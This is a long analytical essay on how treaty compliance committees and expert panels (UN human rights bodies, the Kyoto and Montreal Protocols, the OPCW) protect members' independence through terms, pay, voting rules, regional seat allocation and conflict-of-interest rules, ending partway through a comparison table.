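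In Maastricht University's *When states elect the experts*, Carraro explains that the committees decide by consensus, so a member who pushes a government's line has to persuade colleagues who do not share it, and biased proposals tend to be dropped. Her example is Ahmed Fathalla, a former Egyptian ambassador who chaired the Human Rights Committee. In October 2018, as the committee adopted its interpretation of the right to life, he argued publicly that ending a pregnancy without a legal reason violates that right, which contradicted part of the committee's text. Carraro thinks the need for consensus probably kept his view out.

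The example fits her explanation but does not show that Fathalla was speaking for Egypt, since he may have believed what he said. Carraro's evidence also comes largely from the opinions of people involved in the system. They know the committees well, but some have reason to praise them. foraus' *How independent are independent human rights experts?*, an overview from a Swiss think tank, likewise concludes from existing research that UN experts keep at least some independence and judge fairly objectively.

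Consensus can also filter out justified criticism. If one member protects a friendly government, the others may soften a passage to get her agreement, and readers will never see the stronger version. Consensus also needs enough independent members to work as a filter, because on a committee where four out of five members represent governments, it mostly means agreement among governments.

### Protection during a member's term

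Fixed terms help protect experts from dismissal. Members of the UN human rights committees serve for four years, and under the Addis Ababa guidelines nobody may remove them early unless the treaty provides for it. On the Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee, a member's colleagues must take the first step in any action against her. UNFCCC's *Rules of procedure of the Compliance Committee of the Kyoto Protocol* (2022) allows the full committee, after hearing the member, to suspend her for a serious breach of independence or impartiality, or to recommend that the meeting of the parties end her membership. A government that dislikes her opinions cannot dismiss her, though it can submit evidence against her.

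A government might press a committee member it nominated to resign. Under most of the human rights treaties, the state that nominated a departing member appoints her replacement for the rest of the term. Some of these treaties require the committee to approve the choice. Others require the approval of the parties, which is assumed unless at least half of them object within six weeks. A government that forces out an awkward member can therefore usually expect to replace her with a more obedient one. This is riskier under the Human Rights Committee's treaty, which requires a by-election unless the term has less than six months left.

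Limits on re-election remove one reason to please governments, because a member who cannot serve again does not need their votes. The treaties on torture prevention, disability and enforced disappearance allow two successive terms, while the others set no limit. A two-term limit removes this pressure only in the second term, because a member in her first term needs a new nomination to serve again, normally from her own government. The torture prevention treaty lets another state nominate her, but only if her own government consents.

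Members of the UN committees receive no salary, but the UN pays for their business-class flights and a daily allowance at 140% of the usual rate. A government therefore cannot keep a member at home by refusing to buy her ticket. Sessions take up three to twelve weeks a year, and members sign a register each day and lose the allowance for days they miss. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the secretariat reimburses travel and living costs only for members from some developing and low-income countries (Huggins 2015, *The Desirability of Depoliticization*). The others have to find the money elsewhere, presumably often from their governments.

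A member who is paid only for travel still needs an income, so she needs an employer who will tolerate weeks of absence. Ministries and universities are more likely to do that than most firms, and in many countries the government funds both. A salary for committee work would reduce a member's dependence on her employer, but treaties rarely have the money, and a part-time salary would still leave her dependent on her main job.

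UN rules also forbid members from accepting gifts, honours or payment from a government for their official work. Hospitality is harder to police, and governments sometimes invite members to visit shortly before a review. The UN human rights office thinks these invitations may look like attempts to influence the result, so it refuses to fund the trips and asks members to disclose who paid.

Members also have legal immunity as UN "experts on mission". They cannot be arrested while on mission or sued over what they say or do in their work, even after they leave office. The Malaysian jurist Param Cumaraswamy, who investigated the independence of judges for the UN, had the same status. Two plaintiffs sued him in Malaysia over remarks in an interview, each seeking 112 million US dollars. The UN Secretary-General asserted his immunity without success, and the question went to the International Court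 of Justice. In 1999 the court advised that such experts have immunity even against their own state and that Malaysia had failed in its obligations. But Cumaraswamy had faced the lawsuits throughout, and another expert in his position might have said less.

The wording of an oath can help a member resist pressure, though it does not remove the pressure. The declaration for UN experts includes a promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government, so a minister who gives an instruction is asking the member to break a specific promise. Kyoto members swear to act "honourably, faithfully, impartially and conscientiously", which implies the same duty without stating it.

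Closed deliberation makes it hard for a government to know which members to blame for a decision. Meetings of the Kyoto committee are normally public, but only members, their alternates and secretariat staff may be present when one of its branches drafts and adopts a decision. The published decision must name the members who took part but need not record how each of them voted. This protects a member who wants to keep her vote secret, unless her government privately asks how she voted and expects an answer.

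### The judicial trilemma

Hidden votes also protect members who do their work badly, since outsiders cannot tell a careful member from a careless or biased one. Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack described the underlying trade-off in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017), which draws on interviews with international judges. They argued that an international court can maximise at most two of independence, accountability and transparency. By accountability they mean chiefly that states decide whether a judge gets another term, and by transparency that outsiders can see how each judge voted.

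A judge who seeks reappointment and votes publicly is less independent, because she knows that a government she rules against can oppose her. If she cannot be reappointed, she can vote publicly without that fear, but states lose a way to hold her accountable. If her votes are secret, states can keep the power to reappoint her, but they know little about how she has done her job.

The table applies this reasoning to three courts and to the Human Rights Committee.

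| Body | Term | Can outsiders see individual positions? | Value most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Nine years, not renewable | Yes | Accountability |
| Court of Justice of the EU | Six years, renewable | No | Transparency |
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Yes | Independence |
| UN Human Rights Committee | Four years, renewable without limit | Sometimes; members may sign separate opinions on individual complaints | Independence |

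Members of the Human Rights Committee are more exposed to pressure than judges of the International Court of Justice, because their terms are less than half as long. The pressure comes mainly from their own governments, since a member normally needs her government to renominate her before other states can vote for her. By consistent practice, she takes no part in reviewing her own country, so the most useful things her government can ask for are help for its friends and severity towards its opponents.

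Secrecy protects members less well than the trilemma suggests. Members of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, served four-year terms, renewable once, and the body did not reveal which member had taken which view. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because it objected to decisions by panels on which he had sat, and it did not need to know how he had voted. A government could treat a member of the Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee the same way, since the committee's decisions name everyone who took part. When a committee adopts a finding by consensus, governments can also see that every member accepted it.

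Dunoff and Pollack put independence first and generally prefer to combine it with transparency. For a committee, that would mean a single, longer term and published votes. This would suit members who are retired or whose employers are secure from government pressure, but it would suit others less well. Judges usually have a full-time salary, while a committee member returns to her ordinary job after each session, and her government may control that job even if she can't be re-elected. As long as members are unpaid and part-time, a committee has good reason to keep their votes secret even if it abolishes re-election.

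It would then need another way to deal with members who neglect their duties. Kyoto's suspension procedure is one option, but it covers only breaches of independence and impartiality, so a member who simply did little work would keep her seat until her term ended.

### Separating the facts from the judgement

Bias is harder to detect in technical disputes. If only two people on a committee understand how a country estimates the carbon in its forests, the other members can hardly tell whether a doubt raised by one of them is sincere. Competence clauses are meant to prevent this, but they are usually broad. Kyoto committee members need "recognized competence relating to climate change" and in a relevant field, which may be scientific, technical, socio-economic or legal, so every member could be a lawyer.

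The Kyoto Protocol therefore gives most technical checking to separate expert review teams. Their members also serve as individuals, but they need competence in the areas under review. Each year a team examines an industrialised country's greenhouse gas inventory, questions the government about it and may recommend corrections to the figures. If a problem remains, the team can raise a "question of implementation". The committee's bureau then has seven days to send the question to one of the two branches, which decides whether the country has complied. A country that rejects a team's correction can have the committee settle the matter.

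This division protects both the reviewers and the committee from pressure. The reviewers do not impose the consequences, so a government gains less by pressuring them. The committee starts from the reviewers' record, so a member who wants to excuse a friendly country has to explain why the reviewers were wrong.

Huggins objects that the teams did much more than establish facts. She found that during the protocol's first commitment period, from 2008 to 2012, they took on a central role in helping countries comply, using improvised diplomacy. The facilitative branch, which was supposed to do this under procedural rules, was largely bypassed. She doubts that small teams of technical experts can do such work consistently.

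A review team that finds gaps in a country's forest data can give the government more time and help it fill them, or it can formally record the problem and send it to the committee. Either course may be technically defensible, but the choice can determine whether the country ever faces a finding, so a team that was patient with one country and strict with another would be making compliance policy. By the time Huggins wrote, the enforcement branch had decided only eight substantive matters, so many problems had presumably ended with the review teams.

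The Norwegian lawyer Geir Ulfstein argued for taking politics out of compliance in a 2012 chapter, *Depoliticizing Compliance*. He wrote before Huggins and concentrated on the enforcement branch, so he answers her only indirectly. Huggins quotes him as calling procedural safeguards a "quid pro quo" for giving power to independent bodies. On this view, the fact that experts exercise judgement is not a serious objection, since judges do too, and the remedy is to give the country a hearing and make the experts give reasons rather than return the decision to governments.

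Huggins agrees about safeguards but would still confine the review teams to technical and procedural work and leave diplomacy to the facilitative branch. If later climate agreements give such teams a large role without a committee above them, she wants procedures that fit what the teams do in practice. Her evidence that the teams made political choices seems strong. It is less clear that anyone could stop them from doing so, because a reviewer who asks a government for better data is already negotiating to some extent. Ulfstein's remedy has the advantage of working even if fact and judgement cannot be kept separate, provided it covers the review teams as well as the committee.

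### The missing HFC-23

The Montreal Protocol separates technical advice from policy more strictly. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel may analyse and present technical information, but under its terms of reference it does not recommend policy or judge the merit of national plans. Together with the protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel, it has been trying to explain the excess HFC-23 in the atmosphere. Factories that make the coolant HCFC-22 produce this gas and can capture and destroy it.

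The technology panel estimates emissions from what governments and factories report, while the scientific panel infers them from measurements of the air. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the gap between the two estimates was still between 9.6 and 13.3 kilotonnes in 2025. The technology panel had found no new industry or source that could explain the gap. It noted that a market in credits for destroying HFC-23 had ended in 2015, about when the gap widened, but said any connection would be speculative.

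Atmospheric measurements place part of the gap in eastern China. In November 2025 one delegation proposed asking the panels for more detail on the discrepancy in that region "that began around 2015". Other delegations strongly objected to naming a region, and after two days of argument the parties removed the reference. They asked instead for further analysis of the discrepancy in general. They also invited countries that make HCFC-22 and had not yet explained their methods to do so voluntarily by the end of February 2026.

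Nobody had asked the scientists to change a number, so in that sense the separation held. But governments decided what to ask them, and preferred a question that did not mention China. The panels could still discuss eastern China, since the request covers the whole discrepancy, but they would do so without a clear instruction from the parties. The parties also approve the appointments of those who lead the technology panel's committees, and at the same meeting they renewed four of these appointments for two or four years.

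The technology panel's experts are also volunteers. They told delegates in 2025 that it was difficult to keep people committed for long, particularly those from developed countries. Like unpaid committee members, they depend on employers who can stop giving them time for the work, even though the rules forbid them to take instructions.

Better measurements alone would not settle whether a country had broken the Montreal Protocol. Its Kigali Amendment, which covers HFCs, requires parties to destroy the HFC-23 from their factories "to the extent practicable". The panels can estimate how much gas escaped and describe the equipment that would have destroyed it. Somebody must then decide whether it was practicable for a particular factory to install and run that equipment, and under the protocol's procedure a committee of ten governments would consider that question first.

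## Regional balance and voting rules

The parties to the Montreal Protocol must choose those ten governments on the basis of "equitable geographical distribution", which means sharing the seats fairly among the world's regions. Many treaties use this phrase or one like it. It addresses the objection that a committee drawn from one part of the world should not judge the rest, but it does not define the regions or set the number of seats for each.

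### From a phrase to ten seats

The Montreal procedure itself does not answer either question. The Ozone Secretariat's *Summary of background information on membership of the group of Eastern European* (2026) traces the answer to a rule for the parties' meetings, whose president and rapporteur normally come in turn from the five UN regional groups. The parties apply the same idea to the committee and elect two members from each group, one each year.

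This gives each region the same number of seats, although some regions have many more states than others. The UN lists 23 states in the Eastern European group. They have two seats, about one for every twelve states, while the protocol's other 175 parties share eight seats, about one for every twenty-two. A strictly proportional share would leave Eastern Europe with one seat. Whether the present arrangement is fair depends on whether representation should be equal among regions or among countries.

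The regional groups that fill the seats are informal. Decisions by UN bodies have often endorsed their role, but the UN's Office of Legal Affairs has pointed out that "none of these decisions has ever defined the concept of a regional group". The groups meet in private and, as the UN's lawyers understand it, admit new members by consensus. The Ozone Secretariat passes the nominations on to the meeting but keeps no record of who belongs to which group.

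This looseness causes no trouble as long as everyone agrees. The EU belongs to no regional group, yet the Eastern European group nominated it for the committee for 2019 and 2020, and the Western European group nominated it for 2021 and 2022. The secretariat's list of past members shows Poland serving for six years in a row from 2018, although the rules allow four at most.

Some treaties use six regions instead of five, including CITES, which regulates trade in endangered species, and the convention on wetlands. Several UN climate bodies keep the five groups but add seats for small island states and the least developed countries, which brings the Paris Agreement's committee to twelve members. The added seats represent interests that countries in the same region may not share. Tuvalu and Saudi Arabia both belong to the Asia-Pacific group, but rising seas threaten Tuvalu and Saudi Arabia sells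 oil, so neither could easily speak for the other on climate change.

The Executive Committee of the Montreal Protocol's fund is balanced differently, with seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. In 2004 North Macedonia complained that 13 countries in Eastern Europe and Central Asia had no regional group that could win them a seat. The parties then made one of the developing countries' seats rotate among regions, including "Eastern Europe and Central Asia". They have never said which region Central Asia belongs to for the compliance committee.

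### Kyoto's two blocs

The Kyoto Protocol divided seats by wealth as well as by region, because its obligations also differed by wealth. Only the industrialised countries listed in Annex I of the climate convention had emission targets. Each ten-member branch of the compliance committee has two seats for Annex I parties and two for other parties. Of the remaining six, the seats for Western and Eastern Europe normally go to industrialised countries, and those for Africa, Asia, Latin America and the small islands go to developing ones. Each branch therefore usually has four members from industrialised countries and six from developing countries.

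The voting rules appear in UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), the draft of what became decision 27/CMP.1. At least three-quarters of the members must be present, which means eight in a branch of ten. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a decision needs three-quarters of the votes cast, or eight if all ten members vote. In the enforcement branch, which decides whether industrialised countries have met their commitments, it also needs a majority of the members from Annex I parties and a majority of the members from the other parties.

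The table works out what happens in the enforcement branch when all ten members vote and the split is four to six.

| Votes against | Three-quarters of all votes? | Majority of the four industrialised members? | Majority of the six others? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 industrialised | Yes (8 of 10) | No (2 of 4) | Yes (6 of 6) | Blocked |
| 1 industrialised, 1 other | Yes (8 of 10) | Yes (3 of 4) | Yes (5 of 6) | Adopted |
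| 2 others | Yes (8 of 10) | Yes (4 of 4) | Yes (4 of 6) | Adopted |
| 1 industrialised, 2 others | No (7 of 10) | Yes (3 of 4) | Yes (4 of 6) | Blocked |
| 3 others | No (7 of 10) | Yes (4 of 4) | No (3 of 6) | Blocked |

Any three of the ten members can block a decision, because seven votes fall short of three-quarters. The separate majority required among the six developing-country members makes no difference when everyone votes, since blocking it also takes three members. But the separate majority required among the four industrialised-country members allows two of them to block a decision.

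Abstentions can strengthen the veto further. Only votes for and against count, so if two of the four industrialised members abstain, either of the other two can block a decision alone by voting against it, because a one-to-one tie within the bloc is not a majority.

The veto also depends on who fills the regional seats. Japan is an industrialised country in the Asia-Pacific group. If a Japanese member held the Asian seat, the split would be five to five. Three votes would still be a majority of the industrialised members, so the extra seat would make their veto harder to use, because two of them could no longer block a decision.

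Developing countries could complain that this rule lets industrialised countries shield one another, since only industrialised countries can appear before the enforcement branch and two members from such countries can block a finding. The industrialised countries could answer that they would never have accepted penalties from a body controlled by countries without targets of their own. Both points seem right, and the rule seems to have been necessary for having an enforcement branch at all. It did not stop the branch from deciding cases such as Croatia's.

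Each branch has a chair and a vice-chair, one from an industrialised country and the other from a developing country. The two branches' chairs must also come from different blocs. These four officers form the committee's bureau.

### The tied votes of 2006

The facilitative branch, which gives advice and help rather than penalties, does not need a double majority to make decisions. It still failed to decide its first case. In May 2006 South Africa, as chair of the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, submitted a complaint about national climate reports that industrialised countries should have submitted by 1 January. The secretariat forwarded the complaint to fifteen governments, including Canada, France, Germany and Russia.

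The branch had three weeks to decide whether to take up the case. Some members argued that it could not, because the rules let a party complain on its own behalf but not on behalf of a group, the complaint did not clearly name the countries it was about, and it lacked supporting evidence. After several attempts at consensus, the members voted electronically on 21 June. According to the UNFCCC's *Report to the Compliance Committee on the Deliberations in the Facilitative Branch* (2006), four voted to proceed, four voted against and two abstained. They split five to five on a motion not to proceed.

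Both motions failed, so the branch had neither accepted nor dismissed the case. It dismissed the complaint only against Latvia and Slovenia, whose reports had reached the secretariat before the vote. That decision passed by seven votes to one, with two abstentions. The branch did not decide whether the other thirteen countries had complied. The committee described the votes in its annual report to the parties.

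A simple majority rule would have produced the same result as the three-quarters rule, because both votes were ties. An odd number of members or a casting vote for the chair would have made a tie less likely. The branch could also have avoided the problem with a default rule, under which a case goes ahead, or lapses, unless enough members vote otherwise.

UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2006) lists the ten people who voted and the seat each held, but not their nationalities or how each voted, so it does not show directly whether members voted with their blocs. If the usual split applied, voting by bloc would have produced six votes to proceed and four to drop the case. The motion to drop it received five, so at least one member from a developing country must have supported it.

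The totals still fit a mostly bloc vote. Four industrialised members may have opposed the case throughout while four developing-country members supported it, and the other two may have abstained at first and then voted on opposite sides. Other combinations would give the same totals. A member who voted against their bloc may just have agreed that one country cannot complain for a group. The votes on Latvia and Slovenia are also evidence against strict bloc loyalty, since at least three developing-country members must have voted to dismiss those complaints. In those cases the reports had clearly arrived, and most members accepted that the matter was closed.

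Two of the ten voters were alternates who had replaced members who resigned in May and June. The Kyoto parties elect an alternate for every member, so a resignation does not leave a seat empty. The Montreal committee has no alternates, and in 2025 one region could not agree on a candidate.

### The vacant Montreal seat

The trouble began over which countries belong to the Eastern European group. Kyrgyzstan said that it, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan had taken part in the group at ozone meetings for decades, but none of them is on the UN's list of the group's 23 members. Between 2005 and 2015 the group nominated officials from Central Asia four times for posts running the parties' meetings. It never nominated a Central Asian country for the compliance committee, and neither did any other group. The parties first discussed the group's membership in plenary in 2023.

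At the November 2025 meeting in Nairobi, Kyrgyzstan complained that some members of the group had "unexpectedly" started trying to exclude the five countries and stop them from submitting nominations. It proposed adding the Caucasus and Central Asia to the group's name. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), China supported the Central Asian states, and Russia said that independent states had the right to choose their own group. The EU, Poland, Czechia and others replied that an ozone meeting was the wrong place to discuss the matter.

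The United States asked whether parties were free to choose. The secretariat answered that each group decides whom to admit. The answer was correct but of little help, because the group disagreed about who its members were.

Meanwhile the group had made no nominations for the committee or for a vice-president of the meeting. The other four groups had each nominated one country for the committee: Kenya, Lebanon, Ecuador and Norway. On the evening of Friday, the last day, Kazakhstan nominated itself for a seat on the fund's Executive Committee, and nobody objected. Czechia, whose two-year term on the compliance committee was about to end, then nominated itself for that committee's vacant seat.

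Russia objected that the parties should elect only countries that a regional group had formally nominated. Czechia and Slovakia answered that a country could nominate itself when its group had reached no consensus, and several delegations pointed out that Kazakhstan had just done so. A co-chair confirmed that self-nomination did not break the rules of procedure, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Sixth* (2026). After a 90-minute break, 24 countries, including nine from the Eastern European group, spoke in favour of keeping Czechia on the list. Russia, backed by Kyrgyzstan, said that Czechia did not genuinely represent the region.

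Each side wanted the matter decided in the forum that favoured it. The group works by consensus, so Russia could block Czechia there. In the full meeting, Czechia had many more supporters and would probably have won a vote. But the parties to the Montreal Protocol had never voted on the committee's membership, and probably few wanted to hold their first such vote after ten o'clock at night.

China suggested electing the four countries already agreed on and postponing only the disputed seat. Czechia and the EU preferred to keep all the names in a single text. The parties elected nobody and agreed to hold an extraordinary meeting in July 2026. Five of the committee's ten seats were therefore empty from 1 January, although only one was in dispute.

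The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026) describes the committee as "unable to meet without the full complement of members" during these months. However, the Ozone Secretariat had told the parties that the five remaining members could meet and that three would make a quorum. The secretariat's account of the law is probably more reliable. The committee's next meeting was not due until 18 July, so the vacancies may not have delayed any case. On the secretariat's reading, three countries could have met legally, but a government accused of a breach could have questioned why so few were acting on behalf of all 198 parties.

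In June Russia nominated itself for the seat, although it had argued in November that only a group could nominate. Czechia nominated itself again six days later. An addendum from the Ozone Secretariat lists both candidates, so the parties faced in Bangkok the vote they had avoided in Nairobi.

The parties again avoided a vote. On 14 July the Eastern European states talked until after eleven in the morning, and then Armenia announced that they had agreed on Azerbaijan. Uzbekistan said it had also put itself forward and had withdrawn "in the spirit of compromise". The parties elected Azerbaijan and the four other nominees by acclamation. UNEP records that the meeting closed at noon, fifty minutes after it began.

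Azerbaijan had never served on the committee. In Nairobi it had called for a review of the criteria for regional groups without endorsing either side. It seems to have been chosen in July mainly because both camps could accept it. The extraordinary meeting did not decide whether the Central Asian states belong to the group, so the same dispute can arise again whenever the group has a seat to fill.

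### Consensus and the ballot in other treaties

Eastern European seats have also stayed empty under the Rotterdam Convention, which covers international trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides. The convention's *Bureau of the Conference of the Parties* lists officers serving until 2027, with one from each of the other four regions, but the parties took no decision on a member from Eastern Europe. They also left the region's seats on the Chemical Review Committee undecided for terms beginning in May 2026, according to a decision of the convention. Neither text gives a reason. The bureau and the review committee are not compliance bodies, but they fill their seats through the same five regional groups, so they face the same risk of empty seats.

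The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have settled similar disputes by voting. The 41-member Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) approves inspections and oversees compliance, among other tasks. In November 2023, Russia and three other countries competed for three Eastern European seats on the Council. Interfax's *Russia loses seat on OPCW Executive Council following vote* lists Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania as the winners. EUobserver reported that Russia received the fewest votes and lost its seat for the first time.

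Russia has lost twice more since then. In 2024 Czechia received 128 votes, North Macedonia 86 and Russia 56, according to *Russia fails to get seat at OPCW Executive Council*, a report from the Russian state news agency TASS. In 2025 Slovenia received 122 votes, Slovakia 107 and Russia 51, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*. Ukraine took the third vacant seat that year, according to the Government of Slovenia's *Slovenia elected to the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition* (2025). Armenia also ran and lost.

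The OPCW's meeting reports from March of each year, OPCW (2025) and OPCW (2026), confirm Russia's absence. Both list Russia as an observer when it used its right of reply, so it could answer criticism but not vote.

*Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*, by Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, explains that the 2025 election took place because the Eastern European group could not agree on a list of candidates. The Montreal parties faced the same problem but sought consensus instead of voting. The OPCW's ballot filled every seat on time but left out one side of the dispute. The Montreal parties left half a committee unelected for more than six months, then gave the disputed seat to a country that neither side opposed. Consensus also allows a single determined member to hold up everybody else, a problem familiar from expert panels that work this way.

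### What a regional seat does and does not secure

Regional balance prevents one kind of unfairness, in which a large and well-organised group of countries wins most of the seats on a committee. It also spreads seats within regions to some extent. Fifteen Eastern European states and the EU each held one of the Eastern European group's seats on the Montreal committee at some point between 1990 and 2025. Poland had seven terms and Russia had five, but eight states on the UN's list had none. Russia's last term ended in 2011.

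A regional formula does nothing to ensure that members are competent, and it may make competent members harder to select. Each group usually puts forward exactly as many names as it has seats, and the parties approve them together, so nobody compares candidates from different regions. In the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the Nairobi dispute, no delegate asked how well Czechia had done the job over the previous two years.

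The Kyoto Protocol therefore deals with competence in separate clauses. The parties must be satisfied that members of the enforcement branch have legal experience. When they elect the facilitative branch, they must seek a balance of scientific, technical, socio-economic and legal knowledge. That balance is hard to arrange when five regions, the small islands and two economic blocs make their nominations separately. If each of them nominated a good economist, the branch would meet the seat formula but have no engineer to read a factory report.

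A regional seat also does not guarantee that any particular country in the region will be represented. The formula assumes that neighbours have enough in common to represent one another, but rival states are often neighbours. When the OPCW's members elected Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania in 2023, they filled Eastern Europe's seats correctly, but Russia could not expect those three to represent it. A government in Russia's position may even prefer judges from another continent.

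Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, argued in 2024 that the Council should also take account of what a country has at stake. He said that Russia has almost 37% of the declared sites in Eastern Europe that are open to OPCW inspection, and that it destroyed the world's largest chemical arsenal. The argument has some merit, because a council that regularly deals with Russian sites would benefit from hearing people who know them, and Russia may be less willing to accept decisions it had no vote on.

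However, awarding seats by stake would give them to the governments with the most reason to want lenient decisions, because the more sites a country has, the more often the Council will have to consider its conduct. The states voting in The Hague may have rejected Russia for other reasons, but this concern would apply to any state with a large programme to inspect.

Treaty drafters who want rivals on a committee have to provide for them explicitly. Kyoto did this by basing both the allocation of seats and the voting rule on the division between its two economic blocs, which was the main source of conflict. That worked because the division was clear to everyone in 2005. A formula based on one division may suit a treaty poorly if the parties later divide along another, as members of the Eastern European group have.

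The Montreal committee elected in July 2026 has two members from each region, as its formula requires. China and Russia are not members, and neither is the United States, which had to leave after two terms. If the missing HFC-23 led to a case about Chinese factories, the committee's ten governments would consider it without China. With a seat, China would have had a say in how the committee treated other countries, but it would have had to step aside from its own case.

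## Conflicts of interest and recusal

The Montreal rule that would make China step aside is easy to apply because the members are countries and everyone can see which country a case is about. Applying such a rule to individuals is harder, because a member may have advised the government under review, or be married to someone who campaigns against it, without the rest of the committee knowing. Such a tie is a *conflict of interest* if it could influence her judgement or could reasonably appear to.

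### Actual, apparent and potential conflicts

Some of the most detailed definitions of conflict of interest, quoted in UNFCCC, apply to the review committee of the Stockholm Convention, which restricts persistent organic pollutants (toxic chemicals that break down very slowly). Governments designate the committee's experts, who judge chemicals rather than countries, examining those that governments propose to add to the treaty's lists. Listing brings strict controls, so manufacturers can lose a lot of money.

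A conflict of interest exists when an expert, her partner or the administrative unit that employs her has "a financial or other interest that could unduly influence the expert's position". Other treaties call this a "real" or "actual" conflict. An *apparent* conflict exists when the interest could lead others to question her objectivity, even if it would not necessarily influence her. A *potential* conflict exists when a reasonable person could be unsure whether to report the interest.

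Suppose a toxicologist sits on the committee while it is considering a flame retardant. If her husband owns a large share of the company that makes it, she has an actual conflict, even if she intends to vote for a ban. If the company paid for her laboratory fifteen years ago, the conflict is probably only apparent. If her brother works for an airline that buys seats treated with the chemical, she may not know whether she needs to disclose it. That makes it a potential conflict, and it is sensible to report it.

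One example in the Stockholm rules is any job, consultancy or directorship, paid or unpaid, that the expert held in the past four years with a company that has an interest in the subject. This test would cover many AI experts with recent company ties.

The definition is less clear about officials. Many government-designated experts presumably work for ministries, and a ministry may have a firm policy on a chemical. A literal reading of "other interest" could include that policy, which might give half the committee a conflict. The parties can hardly have meant this, since they chose to have governments designate the experts.

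The Montreal Protocol's technology panel uses a narrower test, under which a conflict arises only when an interest "would influence" the expert's work, not when it could. The toxicologist might honestly reply that her husband's shares would make no difference to her. People are poor judges of their own bias, so the test depends heavily on who applies it. Under the panel's rules, members' disclosures are published on the ozone secretariat's website, which partly makes up for this. The disclosures should include, for example, any significant advice to a government on carrying out the protocol.

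Most compliance committees have shorter rules. The Kyoto Protocol's rules cover "real or apparent" conflicts, and the Cartagena Protocol's cover "direct or indirect" ones. The Aarhus committee agreed at its first meeting that "normal principles" would apply.

### From disclosure to decision

The procedure normally starts with the member, who knows most about her own ties. Stockholm Convention experts sign a declaration of interests before they take part, and disclose relevant activities every year. If the secretariat has doubts about a candidate, it discusses them with the government that proposed her.

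As part of their oath, members of the Kyoto committee swear to disclose immediately any interest in a matter under discussion that may be a conflict, and to take no part in the committee's work on that matter. Members of the Paris committee confirm much the same in writing. The form for technical expert groups under the CBD, the UN treaty on biological diversity, now includes a similar promise, but these experts undertake to withdraw only once a conflict has been established.

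Treaties differ most on who decides whether there is a conflict. Under the Stockholm Convention, the meeting of the parties decides about members, and the review committee decides only about the outside experts it invites. The Aarhus committee and the London Protocol's compliance group decide about their own members. The Cartagena rule requires a member with a conflict to inform the committee and take no part in the recommendation, but does not specify who settles a disagreement. The Basel committee's terms of reference contain no specific rule on conflicts.

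Rule 4 of the Kyoto compliance committee's consolidated rules (UNFCCC) sets out two procedures for conflicts of interest. If a member discloses an interest, the executive secretary of the climate convention tells the committee's bureau, and the bureau tells the full committee that she will take no part, without anyone having to decide whether the interest was serious. If a party submits evidence against her, she can withdraw voluntarily. Otherwise the evidence goes to the full committee, which may excuse her from the case after hearing her side. The committee must note any decision it takes under this rule in its annual report to the parties.

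Under the first procedure, formally disclosing a possible conflict of interest removes a member from the case. A member who wants advice about a tie therefore has a reason to ask informally.

According to UNFCCC's *Evidence from a Party which may indicate a conflict of interest* (2010), Tuomas Kuokkanen, the alternate member whom Croatia later accused, raised the issue informally in October 2009. He and others told the secretariat and the bureau that some members had sat on delegations with positions related to Croatia's case. After informal advice from the secretariat, the bureau concluded that this should not count as a conflict. Since nobody had made a formal disclosure, the bureau did not have to inform the full committee.

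In its later appeal, Croatia called Kuokkanen's involvement a "grave violation of the principle of independence and impartiality" (UNFCCC, *Background information on the evidence from a Party*, 2010). The full committee discussed the matter in September 2010. According to UNFCCC's *Report on the meeting* (2010), Kuokkanen had helped prepare the preliminary finding but not the final decision, and did not vote on either.

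The committee saw no need to consider his position further before the parties dealt with the appeal. The attendance list shows Kuokkanen as a full member at that meeting, and the minutes do not record whether he left the room for this item. Croatia later withdrew the appeal, according to UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011), so the parties did not have to rule on the point.

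### What happens to the seat

Treaty bodies differ in how far a member with a conflict of interest may still take part. The Cartagena rule bars the member only from drafting and adopting the recommendation, so she may apparently still join the discussion. On the Montreal technology panel, the member may have a restricted role or none, depending on the conflict. Kyoto and Paris members must stay out of the committee's work on the matter entirely.

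The Aarhus committee decided in 2004 to treat a member with a conflict of interest as an observer from the start of the case. According to UNECE's *Report on the fifth meeting* (2004), she should not take part in formal discussions or attend the closed meetings where the committee prepares and adopts its findings. The same report allows observers to comment in the open discussion if the chair invites them. Read literally, the procedure gives a member with a conflict less say than an ordinary observer, which is probably wise because her colleagues would find it harder to discount her comments.

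Under the Kyoto and Paris rules, an alternate acts for a member who is absent from all or part of a meeting, and may vote in her place. This presumably covers a member who withdraws from a single case. The Aarhus procedure of 2004 provides no substitute, so when a member withdraws, the others continue without her.

Alternates help a committee meet its quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present. A Kyoto branch needs eight of its ten members, so without alternates, three withdrawals would stop it from deciding anything. The full committee of twenty needs fifteen. In September 2010, alternates filled six of the twenty seats. Without them, at most fourteen members could have attended, too few for a quorum. The recorded reasons for the empty seats were resignations and absences, not conflicts of interest.

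Recusals are meant to keep a case fair, but they can also shift the balance of votes. If two of the four members from industrialised countries in Kyoto's enforcement branch withdrew, the effect would be like two abstentions. Unless they were replaced, either of the remaining two could block a decision alone.

The Paris committee checks for a quorum when a meeting opens and again before each decision. So a member who leaves the room for one item does not count toward the quorum for it, but an alternate who takes her place does.

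### When the member's own country is under review

Every member of a compliance committee is tied to a state by nationality. A professor of marine law, for example, might sit on a committee that is about to consider whether her own government broke the treaty. That government nominated her but has never employed her. The table shows how six sets of rules apply to her case.

| Body | Rule | What she may do |
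|---|---|---|
| Aarhus committee | Citizenship is not in itself a conflict | Take full part, unless she has another tie |
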